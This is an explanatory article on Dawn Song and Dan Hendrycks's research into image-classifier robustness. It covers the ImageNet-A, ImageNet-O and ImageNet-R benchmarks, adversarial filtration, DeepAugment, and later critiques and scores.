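# Dawn Song and Dan Hendrycks on natural adversarial examples and robustness

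## Image classifiers, distribution shift and the start of the collaboration

Dawn Song, a computer security researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and Dan Hendrycks, who earned his doctorate there and now heads the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, co-wrote two papers on the mistakes image classifiers make with pictures unlike their training data. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a test set of unaltered photographs that a standard classifier gets wrong. A later version added ImageNet-O, whose pictures show things outside the classifier's list of classes. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions of familiar objects, and three other test sets. The final versions of both papers appeared at conferences in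 2021.

### What a classifier outputs and what a test score measures

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and outputs a label and a confidence. The network computes a score z_k for every class k on its list. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which are positive and add up to 1. The label is the class with the largest probability, and the confidence is that probability. A classifier with a thousand classes therefore assigns one of them to any picture, even a picture of a blank wall. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that labels given with 60% confidence are correct six times in ten. Classifiers are not necessarily calibrated, so researchers have to measure calibration.

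ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs. Its 1,000-class version, which has about 1.28 million training images, is the standard dataset for training and testing image classifiers. Its makers searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for each class and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to pick out the pictures that showed it. ResNet-50, the baseline model in both papers, is a 2015 convolutional network, a type of model that applies the same small filters to every part of an image. It has about 25 million adjustable parameters and mislabels 23.9% of ImageNet's test images.

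Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, spell out the assumption behind using a figure like 23.9% to predict how a classifier will do on other pictures. Researchers want to know its error rate over the whole distribution D from which pictures come, L_D(f) = P(f(x) ≠ y), where f(x) is the classifier's label for picture x and y is the true one. Nobody can compute that rate, so researchers estimate it by counting errors on a finite test set S. Chance is a small problem, since 10,000 test pictures are enough to estimate accuracy to within about one percentage point. The larger problem is that the estimate applies to future pictures only if they too come from D. ImageNet's D is unusual, because its annotators had instructions to leave out paintings and drawings, and many of its test pictures are simple close-ups. A classifier can score high on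 them and still get almost any score on pictures from a different source.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Robustness is how well the model keeps its accuracy under shift or attack. Researchers study shift either by altering images they already have (synthetic shift) or by finding unmodified images that differ from the training data (natural shift).

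### ImageNet-C and ImageNetV2

ImageNet-C is the usual example of synthetic shift. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) used software to apply 15 corruptions to ImageNet's test images: three kinds of noise, four of blur, four of weather and lighting (snow, frost, fog, brightness) and four digital ones such as pixelation and JPEG compression. Each corruption has five levels of severity, which makes 75 versions of the test set. Models are supposed to train only on clean images, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well they classify images with corruptions they weren't trained on.

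For each corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a model's error rates over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012. The average over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, so AlexNet scores 100 by construction. ResNet-50 scores 76.7, with 57 on brightness and 89 on frosted-glass blur. It also makes fewer errors than AlexNet on clean pictures, 23.9% against 43.5%, so its lower score does not by itself show that it withstands corruption better. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also use a relative measure, which subtracts each model's clean error before dividing and so counts only the errors that corruption adds. On this measure ResNet-50 scores 105.0, which means that corruption reduces its accuracy slightly more than it reduces AlexNet's. They concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet. The conclusion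 does not apply to every later design, since ResNeXt-101, a larger descendant of ResNet, scores 80.1 in their own results.

The corresponding example for natural shift is ImageNetV2. Recht and colleagues, also at Berkeley, built a new test set of 10,000 images by repeating the steps used to make the original ImageNet test set. They took pictures from Flickr from a similar period and gave Mechanical Turk workers much the same task. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points across a wide range of models, and the best of them went from 83% to 72%. Every model should have scored about the same on both sets if test accuracy measured what people took it to measure.

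The results are evidence against overfitting, the possibility that years of tuning had fitted the models to the old test pictures. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and the new accuracy follows the old one along a straight line, new = 1.11 × old − 20.2 (in percent). A slope above 1 means that each point gained on the old test brought slightly more than a point on the new one, whereas overfitting would have brought smaller and smaller gains. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder pictures and showed that the scores are sensitive to the choice of pictures. They recorded what fraction of workers had picked each image as an example of its class. A test set made of the most frequently picked images raised average accuracy by about 2 points over the original test, while one that matched the original's pick rates lowered it by about 12, although both sets were correctly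 labeled.

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Logan Engstrom and colleagues found biases in how ImageNetV2 was assembled. Correcting for these biases shrinks the drop to 3.6%, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. ImageNetV2 is therefore better evidence for the straight line than for any large loss of accuracy on new photographs.

Software altered the images in ImageNet-C, so the experimenter knows exactly what changed, but results on simulated fog may be a poor guide to results on real fog. ImageNetV2 consists of real photographs, but Recht and colleagues say they do not know which properties of the new photographs cause the errors.

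### Deliberate attacks

Neither dataset involves anyone who wants the classifier to fail. Most research on robustness at the time did, and it concerned perturbation-based adversarial examples. Take a picture x with true label y, which the classifier f labels correctly. An adversarial example is x + d, where the change d satisfies

‖d‖ ≤ ε and f(x + d) ≠ y.

Here d contains the small change to each colour value of each pixel, ‖d‖ is its size, and ε is the largest size the attacker is allowed. Researchers often measure size as the largest change to any single value. With ε = 8/255, no value can then change by more than 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which a person would hardly notice.

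Finding such a d is a matter of running training backwards. Training adjusts the network so as to lower its loss, a number that is high when the true class gets a low probability. The attacker leaves the network alone and adjusts the picture so as to raise the loss:

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t, y)) ).

The gradient ∇L gives the direction that increases the loss for each pixel value. The attacker moves each value by a small step α in that direction, and the operation Π brings any value that is more than ε from the original back within that limit. Repeating these steps ten times produces a strong attack.

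ImageNet-C measures average performance, while adversarial robustness concerns the worst case. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as the expected accuracy over a range of corruptions, E_c[ P(f(c(x)) = y) ], where each corruption c is chosen without regard to the classifier. Adversarial robustness is accuracy under the most damaging perturbation d within the budget. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. Recht and colleagues tested a model trained to resist small perturbations on their re-collected version of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images, and its result fell almost exactly on the line formed by the undefended models. One model on one dataset is weak evidence, but it gave no sign that resistance to attack carries over to natural shift.

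Justin Gilmer, a Google researcher who later co-wrote the second of the two papers, and several colleagues had raised a different objection in 2018. They argued that real attackers seldom have to limit themselves to tiny changes, because they can often submit any input. Such an attacker doesn't need gradients and can look for photographs that the classifier already gets wrong, which is the idea behind ImageNet-A.

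### Texture and background

In 2019, one explanation for why a classifier with high test accuracy would fail on a picture that a child could name was the texture-bias hypothesis. In *ImageNet-Trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture* (2019), Robert Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the style of an artwork, to replace the surface textures of ImageNet pictures while keeping the shapes. They concluded that convolutional networks rely on texture and make too little use of shape. Such a network would identify an animal by its fur rather than its outline. This works on ordinary photographs, where fur and outline nearly always appear together, and the weakness shows only in images that separate them, such as line drawings. Geirhos and colleagues proposed training on the repainted pictures so that networks could no longer rely on texture.

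A related explanation is that classifiers rely on spurious cues, which are features that accompany a class in the training data but don't define it. Photographs of cows tend to include green pasture, so a classifier can score well on "cow" by detecting pasture. It will then misclassify a cow on a beach, and perhaps an empty field. Pasture, unlike texture, isn't part of the animal. The ordinary test set hides reliance on either one, because its pictures come from the same source as the training pictures and contain the same regularities.

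### What Song and Hendrycks brought

Song came to these questions from computer security. Schmidt Sciences' profile *Dawn Song* describes her as a leading scholar in that field, with a doctorate from Berkeley and an earlier post at Carnegie Mellon University. A workshop biography, also titled *Dawn Song*, lists work on software, network and distributed-systems security and on applied cryptography. Security researchers assume that someone will try to break the system. With Ivan Evtimov, Kevin Eykholt and others, she wrote *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017), which extended adversarial examples to physical objects by using stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier mistake it for a different sign. In *Challenges for AI Safety in Adversarial Settings*, Song (2023) mentioned that an artefact from this line of work is in the permanent collection of the Science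 Museum in London.

Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $330,000 over three years to UC Berkeley for Song's research on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety", and listed it under potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence. In June 2025 it recommended $3,390,000 over three years for a project led by Song to benchmark AI systems' ability to carry out cyber-attacks, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark* (2025).

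Hendrycks brought the habit of building test sets to his work with Song. Before their papers together, he and Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University introduced ImageNet-C in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (July 2018). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, paid for part of that research.

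On his Berkeley home page, Hendrycks names Song and Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the university, as his doctoral advisers. The title page of his dissertation, *Machine Learning Safety* (Hendrycks, 2022), lists Steinhardt as chair of the committee and Song as co-chair, with Dietterich among the other members. In the introduction, Hendrycks divides the problem of unfamiliar inputs into two tasks. A model should withstand a change in its data, and where it cannot, it should detect the change. The second task, out-of-distribution detection, involves recognising that an input belongs to none of the classes the model was trained on.

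Two other joint papers, both included in the dissertation's chapter on reliability, fit this division. Hendrycks and Song wrote *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* with Mantas Mazeika and Saurav Kadavath for NeurIPS 2019. During training, they had a classifier also predict how far a picture had been rotated, a task that needs no human labels. This improved out-of-distribution detection in the difficult case where the unfamiliar pictures closely resemble the familiar ones.

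*Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, which Song and Hendrycks wrote with four colleagues for the 2020 ACL conference, studied text rather than images. It tested pretrained language models on text from a new source, of a new length or in a new genre. Pretrained models are trained on a larger or different dataset before they are trained for the task at hand. The models were moderately robust to these changes. Their accuracy on familiar text did not reliably predict their accuracy on unfamiliar text, whereas Recht and colleagues had found a straight-line relationship between the two for images.

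*Natural Adversarial Examples* has five authors: Hendrycks, Kevin Zhao, Steven Basart, Steinhardt and Song. *The Many Faces of Robustness* has thirteen: Hendrycks, Basart, Norman Mu, Kadavath, Frank Wang, Evan Dorundo, Rahul Desai, Tyler Zhu, Samyak Parajuli, Mike Guo, Song, Steinhardt and Gilmer. Neither paper records who did what, beyond marking Zhao and Basart as equal contributors on the first and Basart and Mu on the second. Machine learning papers customarily list the person who led the work first and the senior researchers towards the end, which would make Hendrycks the lead on both and Song one of the supervisors. This inference from the order of names is not enough to credit either of them with a particular dataset or argument.

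## Natural adversarial examples: photographs chosen because a classifier fails on them

A natural adversarial example is an unmodified photograph of something a person can recognise, selected because a classifier gets it wrong. The usual definition of an adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a model fail. Hendrycks and colleagues also wanted inputs that cause failure, but they found them by searching a large collection of photographs and keeping the ones the classifier got wrong.

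A perturbed image, by contrast, starts out correctly labelled, and software adds the noise and fog in ImageNet-C regardless of the classifier. ImageNet-A also contains fog, poor focus and leaves in front of animals, but these were there when someone took the photograph. A hard photograph doesn't count as a natural adversarial example if it is too dark for anyone to identify what it shows, or if it shows a Norfolk terrier that few people could tell from a Norwich terrier. Whether a photograph counts also depends on the classifier, since a later model may correctly label one that ResNet-50 gets wrong.

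### Adversarial filtration, step by step

Adversarial filtration means building a test set by discarding the examples that a chosen model handles correctly. Hendrycks and colleagues first cut ImageNet's 1,000 classes to 200, chosen so that confusing any two would be an egregious error, such as mistaking a Persian cat for a candle. They left out rare classes (snow leopard), things that had changed since 2012 (iPod), abstract classes (spiral), common backdrops (valley) and classes that overlap (bee and honeycomb).

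They then downloaded photographs of each class, mainly from Flickr and from iNaturalist, where people share pictures of wildlife. They relied on labels and tags that users had added, because search engines rank images with convolutional networks and would tend to miss the pictures on which such networks fail. They cannot have avoided search engines entirely, since *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) lists the search engine DuckDuckGo among the sources.

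The team filtered the photographs with two ResNet-50 models. One was fine-tuned on the 200 classes, and the other was an ordinary 1,000-class model restricted to the 200 relevant outputs. The models classified ten crops of each photograph, and the team removed the photograph if any crop received the correct label. They also removed it if either model gave the true class more than 15% confidence, to exclude near misses. Some confusions, such as Persian cat with lynx, appeared far too often, so in a second pass the team kept at most 15 examples of each confusion. They then selected 7,500 clear photographs by hand, each showing a single class.

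The team downloaded 81,413 dragonfly pictures from iNaturalist. A basic filter left 8,925, which they cut to a shortlist of 1,452. They chose 80 of these, about one in a thousand of the pictures downloaded, though they say they could have taken hundreds more. A score on ImageNet-A doesn't measure how often a classifier fails on dragonflies in general, because the test contains only rare pictures that a classifier got wrong.

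ResNet-50 made several kinds of mistakes. It labeled a candle a jack-o'-lantern with 99.94% confidence, although the picture contained no pumpkin or carved face. It labeled a dragonfly a banana, presumably because of a yellow shovel nearby. In successive frames of a video, it labeled a swimming alligator a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

### The first scores and what the team inferred from them

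ResNet-50 scored 2.17% on ImageNet-A. It should have scored 0% after the filtering, but the team tested a newly trained ResNet-50, which made slightly different mistakes from the two models used to filter the images. Random guessing among 200 classes would score 0.5%. People score about 90%, according to *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026). The main results in the paper's final version (2021) were as follows.

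| Model or change | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 2.17% |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 1.68% |
| ResNet-50 with style-transferred pictures | 2.30% |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix, which blends several altered copies of a picture | 3.8% |
| ResNet-50 with CutMix, which pastes parts of one picture into another | 7.3% |
| ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-21K, with about ten times more labelled pictures | 11.41% |
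| Res2Net-50, with redesigned building blocks | 14.59% |
| Res2Net-152, a deeper version | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base, a vision transformer | 28.2% |

Hendrycks and colleagues inferred that classifiers share weaknesses, because DenseNet-121 and VGG-19 scored only 2.16% and 2.11% on ImageNet-A even though neither was used to filter the pictures. If each network made its own mistakes, pictures chosen because ResNet-50 failed on them would have been little harder than ordinary ones for DenseNet-121. The failures also persisted when the team fine-tuned ResNet-50 on 80% of ImageNet-A, about 6,000 pictures. It still classified less than 2% of the remaining pictures correctly.

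They favoured better architectures because these brought the largest gains in their experiments. None of the data augmentations added much more than 5 points and extra labelled data added 9, while Res2Net-152 gained 20 points over the baseline with no extra data. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because DeiT was also trained with Mixup, an augmentation that by itself had added about 4 points to ResNet-50, and because they tested extra data only on a small network and only up to about 14 million pictures.

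Noisy Student, a very large network that had also learned from a Google collection of 300 million images, had already reached 83.7% in 2020, according to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021). The final version described performance as far from the ceiling, which was true of the models in its table but not of the best model available.

### ImageNet-O and its chance level

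ImageNet-O tests out-of-distribution detection. Its 2,000 pictures come from the full ImageNet collection of about 21,000 classes, excluding the standard 1,000. The unknown classes include verdigris and photosphere (the visible surface of the sun). A good classifier should have low confidence in any label it gives such pictures, so Hendrycks and colleagues kept the ones to which ResNet-50 gave a known label with high confidence.

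To score a model, they mix these pictures with the ordinary test pictures of 200 known classes, 50 per class, which makes 10,000. The model gives every picture an anomaly score, usually based on how low its highest class probability is. Flagging the pictures with the highest anomaly scores yields a certain precision (the share of flagged pictures that really are anomalies) and a certain recall (the share of all anomalies that it flags). The measure is the area under the curve of precision against recall, or AUPR, with a maximum of 100%. If the anomaly scores were random, any batch of flagged pictures would contain anomalies in the same proportion as the whole set, whatever its size. The expected precision, and so the AUPR, would be

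2,000 / (2,000 + 10,000) = 1/6 ≈ 16.67%.

ResNet-50 scored 16.2%, slightly below chance, as expected when the filter selects the unknown pictures about which ResNet-50 was most confident. DeiT-base reached only 24.8%. Training ResNet-50 to predict how far a picture had been rotated, which Hendrycks and Song had earlier found useful for detecting unfamiliar pictures, left its score at 16.2%.

Many ImageNet-O pictures that were supposed to show unknown objects contain known ones. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random pictures from the dataset and found an object from the standard 1,000 classes in 20.2% of those they could judge. The share is probably smaller for a model that uses only 200 of those classes. Sometimes the classes themselves overlap, as with "pickle" and "cucumber", and sometimes a known object happens to be in the picture. These errors put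 better models at a disadvantage, because a strong classifier that recognises the known object reports high confidence, which counts as a failure to detect an anomaly. A weak classifier that misses the object has low confidence and is scored as correct.

Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that a test of this kind can be both clean and difficult only if someone checks every picture by hand. They did this checking for a replacement, NINCO, which has 5,879 pictures in 64 classes. Researchers still use the older set, and *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) includes both.

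### The knee

Taori and colleagues plotted many models' ImageNet-A scores against their accuracy on ordinary pictures of the same 200 classes. Models with lower ordinary accuracy than ResNet-50 score close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each additional point of ordinary accuracy corresponds to a gain of at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. The corresponding gain is only 1.11 points on ImageNetV2, whose pictures were not chosen because a model failed on them.

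The shape results from the filter, which kept only photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified. ResNet-50 therefore scores zero, as does any model that makes the same mistakes, but accuracy rises quickly for models that make different ones. Taori and colleagues concluded that adversarial filtration does not necessarily produce a harder distribution shift. They cite Swag, a filtered test of common-sense reasoning in language, as a similar case. When Swag came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later a new model, BERT, scored 86%.

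ResNet-50's failures do transfer despite the knee, since DenseNet and DeiT failed on most of the pictures. But the knee means that the size of the drop is a poor measure of how far classifiers were from human vision. The drop from about 90% to 2% depends on which model did the filtering, and a set filtered with AlexNet would presumably have been much easier for ResNet-50.

### Small objects and distracting backgrounds

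Hendrycks and colleagues attributed many failures to reliance on texture, colour and background. Li and colleagues examined the background more closely and noticed that objects in ImageNet-A are often small, surrounded by clutter or in odd places, such as a stingray on a beach. For 100 of the pictures, they computed which regions had most influenced a classifier's answer. In about 70% of the misclassified pictures, those regions did not overlap the object.

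They then had ten volunteers crop the pictures to the labelled object, which raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0% to 25.17%. Cropping removes the background but also enlarges the object, so Li and colleagues repeated the test with each object kept at roughly its original size. ResNet-50 scored 16.94%, so about two thirds of the gain came from removing the background and one third from enlarging the object. Cropping raised the accuracy of the best network they tested from 44.73% to 59.63%, so many pictures stayed difficult even with most of the background removed.

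To compare networks with people, Li and colleagues built a subset of 3,286 pictures with less background, again excluding those that ResNet-50 could recognise. Two people scored 79.5% and 76.7% on a sample of 600, and the best network scored 49.57% on the whole subset. Two people are a small sample, but the large gap indicates that the background does not fully explain the networks' errors.

Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, used an even simpler method to raise ResNet-50's score from 0.09% to 14.58%. They enlarged each picture and kept only its centre, without using any information about where the object was. They call this effect centre bias, and it is much weaker in ImageNet and ImageNet-R. The ten-crop filter would not have caught it, because standard crops keep most of the picture, so an object that is small in the whole picture stays small in every crop.

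Taesiri and colleagues also gave each model many zoomed versions of a picture and counted it as correct if any version produced the right label. With 324 versions and 200 classes, guessing a different class each time would score 100%, so that test proves little. With the 36 most useful versions, guessing would score 18% (36/200), and ResNet-50 scored 55.68%. This is an upper bound, because a classifier in use has no label to show which of its 36 answers is right. Still, ResNet-50 could label over half the pictures correctly at a suitable zoom, so some of the later progress on ImageNet-A may have come from models getting better at finding the object rather than at recognising it in unusual forms.

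### Wrong labels

Adversarial filtration is likely to keep a mislabeled photograph, because a classifier that identifies the object correctly appears to be wrong. Human review is supposed to catch these photographs. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) estimate how many it missed. They use two models whose errors are largely uncorrelated: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and SigLIP2-g, which was trained to match images with text.

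They consider only pictures on which the two models agree. On the original ImageNet, whose test labels they had corrected by hand, the agreed answer is wrong in 2.57% of cases for the classes used in ImageNet-A. On ImageNet-A the models agree on 3,541 pictures, and the agreed answer contradicts the given label in 14.80% of them. Volkov and colleagues put the excess down to wrong labels:

(14.80% − 2.57%) × 3,541 ≈ 433.

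The same calculation for ImageNet-R gives (4.99% − 2.97%) × 22,622 ≈ 456. The two results are 5.8% of the 7,500 pictures in ImageNet-A and 1.5% of the 30,000 in ImageNet-R.

They describe both numbers as lower bounds, since the method ignores wrong labels among pictures on which the models disagree. But the method also assumes that the two models make the same mistake no more often on the new pictures than on ImageNet. That is uncertain for ImageNet-R and doubtful for ImageNet-A, because the team selected ImageNet-A's pictures for being misleading and then showed that they mislead many networks at once. Some of the 433 may be correctly labelled pictures that fooled both models.

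Li and colleagues provide a rough check. Their volunteers, who knew the labels, removed only 127 pictures, either because a picture showed several classes or because the volunteers could not recognise the labelled object. But a volunteer would be unlikely to notice that a butterfly was labelled as the wrong species. If the estimate of 433 is right, a model that identified every object correctly would score about 94%.

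### Scores since CLIP

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, which learns from pictures and their captions on the internet instead of from a fixed list of classes. To classify a picture, it compares the picture with a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dragonfly", and chooses the best match. This is called zero-shot classification because the model was not trained on ImageNet's labels. Taesiri and colleagues compared the CLIP model ViT-L/14 with two models trained on ImageNet, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, CLIP scored 75.03% and the other two both scored 75.75%. On ImageNet-A, CLIP scored 71.28%, ResNet-50 scored 0.21% and the vision transformer scored 9.64%.

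CLIP scored below the 83.7% that Noisy Student had already reached, but it came fairly close without ImageNet's labels, and later developers followed its approach. Its success also weakens the case for architecture as the main remedy. CLIP is a transformer, and larger than the one that scored 9.64%, but Taesiri and colleagues attribute its advantage to the variety of poses, styles and shapes in its training data. Li and colleagues had warned that internet data may come from the same sources as ImageNet-A, so some of the gain could come from training on similar or even identical photographs.

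Later models trained on images and text leave little room for improvement on ImageNet-A. *Perception Encoder* (2025) lists zero-shot scores of 85.6% for BASIC, 90.1% for LiT-22B and 90.2% for CoCa, and reports that its own model, from Meta, outperforms all others of this type on zero-shot classification. These scores match the figure for people and approach the 94% that the label errors may allow. ImageNet-A is still used, however. *IronViT* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes it among its zero-shot tests, on which Meta's model and SigLIP2 have the best averages.

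Adversarial training still does not help models classify natural adversarial examples. In April 2026 Jia and colleagues tested several versions of CLIP that other researchers had fine-tuned to resist small perturbations. These models scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A, below standard CLIP, and only 31.6% on photographs of objects with misleading words attached. SigLIP2 did best overall.

Hendrycks and colleagues had obtained a weaker result of the same kind in 2019. Training a ResNeXt-50 against a ten-step attack raised its ImageNet-A accuracy very slightly but lowered its accuracy on ordinary pictures from 89.22% to 81.88%. Networks that got almost everything wrong on ImageNet-A could not get much worse at it. Because CLIP starts with a high score, the 2026 result is better evidence that training a model to resist small perturbations can make it worse at unusual photographs.

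The training method matters, however. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, AdvProp, which adds perturbed pictures to the training examples, raised the score of the network EfficientNet-B7 from 38.09% to 44.70%.

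## Whether robustness is one property or many

By 2020 researchers had several theories of what makes a classifier robust, but had tested them on different data and got conflicting results. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks and colleagues asked whether a method that helps under one distribution shift also helps under others, and whether gains on synthetic tests such as ImageNet-C carry over to unaltered pictures. If both are true, robustness is close to a single property, and one good test set is enough to measure it.

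Hendrycks, Song and their colleagues compared larger models, pretraining, data augmentation and self-attention, a component that lets a network combine information from distant parts of a picture. Existing natural test sets were poorly suited to distinguishing between theories of robustness, because their pictures differed from ImageNet in time, place and camera all at once. The team built four new datasets, two of which change one thing at a time.

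### The four datasets

ImageNet-R has 30,000 pictures of paintings, cartoons, origami, tattoos, toys, sculptures and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. The team searched Flickr for phrases such as "lighthouse cartoon", Mechanical Turk workers picked out the correct results, and graduate students checked them again. The team also added line drawings from an earlier dataset, ImageNet-Sketch. A rendition usually keeps an object's overall shape but not its natural texture.

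StreetView StoreFronts contains images of shopfronts cropped from Google's street photographs, each labelled with one of 20 types of business, such as bakery or pharmacy. The 200,000 training pictures were taken in the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019 with a newer camera system. Each test set differs from the training set in only one way: its pictures come from 2017, from 2018, from an older camera or from France.

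DeepFashion Remixed applies the same idea to an existing collection of clothing photographs. Its 48,000 training pictures show garments at medium size, partly hidden and without zoom. Each of its eight test sets changes the size, occlusion, viewpoint or zoom. A picture can show several garments, so the score is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100.

Real Blurry Images has 1,000 photographs, which the team found by adding the word "blurry" to the names of 100 ImageNet classes. It is the real-world counterpart of the simulated blur in ImageNet-C.

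### DeepAugment

The team also devised DeepAugment, a data augmentation that passes a picture through a deliberately damaged image-to-image network (one that takes in a picture and outputs another). Most augmentations edit the picture directly, for example by rotating or recolouring it.

Hendrycks and colleagues distorted training pictures using two existing networks, one built to compress pictures and one to increase their resolution. Their program distorts each network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, with randomly chosen operations such as setting weights to zero or reversing their sign. The program has a 5% chance of choosing new weight distortions at each picture, so each set lasts about 20 pictures on average. As each picture passes through, the program also distorts the activations, the values that one layer passes to the next. The output still shows the same object,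 often with a changed texture, and keeps the original label. Running all of ImageNet through both networks produces two distorted copies, and the classifier trains on these together with the originals.

A variant called Noise2Net, which uses untrained networks with random weights, reduced ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R to 57.6%, compared with 57.8% for the standard version. This suggests that what the networks have learned matters little, and that the benefit probably comes from the variety of the distortions.

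### What helped where

The table gives the main results for ResNet-50. The figures are error rates in percent, except in the ImageNet-C column, which gives mean corruption error, and the last column, which gives mAP, where higher is better. A dash means the team reported no result.

| Change to ResNet-50 | ImageNet, same 200 classes | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C | Real Blurry Images | Storefronts in France | DeepFashion Remixed (mAP) |
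|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 | 63.9 | 76.7 | 58.7 | 56.7 | 55.1 |
| Larger model (ResNet-152) | 6.8 | 58.7 | 69.3 | 54.3 | – | 57.1 |
| Self-attention | 7.0 | 63.2 | 70.0 | 56.5 | – | 55.3 |
| Pretraining on ImageNet-21K | 7.0 | 62.8 | 65.8 | 54.8 | – | 58.3 |
| Style transfer | 8.9 | 58.5 | 69.3 | 56.7 | 59.3 | 57.1 |
| AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 | 65.3 | 54.4 | 55.4 | 57.3 |
| DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 | 60.4 | 54.2 | 59.1 | 56.3 |
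| DeepAugment with AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 51.7 | – | – |
| Adversarial training | 25.1 | 68.6 | 94.0 | 71.6 | – | – |

DeepAugment with AugMix barely changes the error on ordinary pictures, from 7.9% to 8.0%, and cuts the error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 53.2%. The gap between the two errors shrinks from 56.0 to 45.2 points. Adversarial training shrinks it further, to 43.5 points, but only by raising both errors, and it triples the error on ordinary pictures. The size of the gap is therefore a poor measure of robustness by itself, since a classifier that guessed at random would have no gap.

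The same combination did best on Real Blurry Images, and models that ranked well on simulated blur generally ranked well on real blur. But the gains were much smaller on the real photographs. Average error fell from 65% to 45% on ImageNet-C's blurs and from 58.7% to 51.7% on real blur. Real Blurry Images has only 1,000 pictures, so each score is uncertain by about 3 points either way. The scores are therefore too imprecise to rank AugMix, DeepAugment and the larger model, which are within 0.2 points of one another.

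Changing the camera or year raised ResNet-50's error on the storefront images by at most 1.4 points, from 27.2%. Switching to French storefronts raised it to 56.7%. AugMix lowered that figure by 1.3 points, and the other augmentations raised it. Hendrycks and colleagues noticed that the French pictures had different architecture and shopfront designs. Distorting textures would not teach a network to handle those differences. They tested only augmentations on this dataset because they could keep each version of it for only 30 days.

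On DeepFashion Remixed, the methods that raised the score under distribution shift raised the ordinary score by about as much. Pretraining, for example, added 3.2 points to both. The team concluded that only ordinary accuracy seemed to matter on this dataset.

Pretraining and self-attention helped on ImageNet-A but did little on ImageNet-R, while augmentation helped mainly on ImageNet-R. Both tests consist of unaltered pictures, so even "robustness to natural shift" is too broad a description of what each method improves.

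### Effective robustness

Part of *The Many Faces of Robustness* disputes claims by Taori and colleagues, who had circulated an early version of their paper in late 2019. They had found that data augmentation did not significantly improve robustness on real photographs, and they doubted that synthetic tests could substitute for natural ones. Their full study covers 204 models under 213 test conditions.

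They begin with a problem of measurement. Suppose one model falls from 80% on the ordinary test to 75% under shift, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted pictures, but only because it was more accurate to begin with. To separate the two effects, Taori and colleagues fit a curve β to 78 standard models, which predicts accuracy under shift from ordinary accuracy. The effective robustness of a model f is the amount by which it beats the prediction:

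ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_ordinary(f)).

A method can raise effective robustness (ρ) simply by lowering ordinary accuracy, as adversarial training tends to do. They therefore also measure relative robustness, which is how much the method changes the same model's accuracy on the shifted data, and count a method as useful only if both numbers are positive. On a test of neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness but were 8.5 points less accurate than the same networks trained normally.

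The correlation between robustness to synthetic shift and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 0.24 for image corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 none. These correlations are weak evidence that the two kinds of robustness are separate in general, because almost every model was within about 2 points of the curve on ImageNetV2, which left little effective robustness to predict.

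ImageNet-R was a better test, and Taori and colleagues added it to their study along with the DeepAugment models. They agreed that DeepAugment with AugMix improves robustness there, with an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ResNeXt-101 and 10.2 on ResNet-50. This disproves the strong claim that methods developed on synthetic shift cannot help on natural shift. Across all models, robustness to the renditions in ImageNet-R still correlated only weakly with robustness to corruptions (0.35) and to attacks (0.30). Among models with a robustness method other than adversarial training or extra data, however, the correlation with robustness to corruptions was 0.76.

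They still disagreed about how far this result extends. Hendrycks and colleagues called their findings "a resounding validation of using synthetic benchmarks to measure model robustness". But Taori and colleagues found that DeepAugment gave no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in varied scenes. The storefront and clothing results also count against a general validation. ImageNet-C seems to be a fair guide to natural blur and changes of texture, but a poor guide to other natural shifts.

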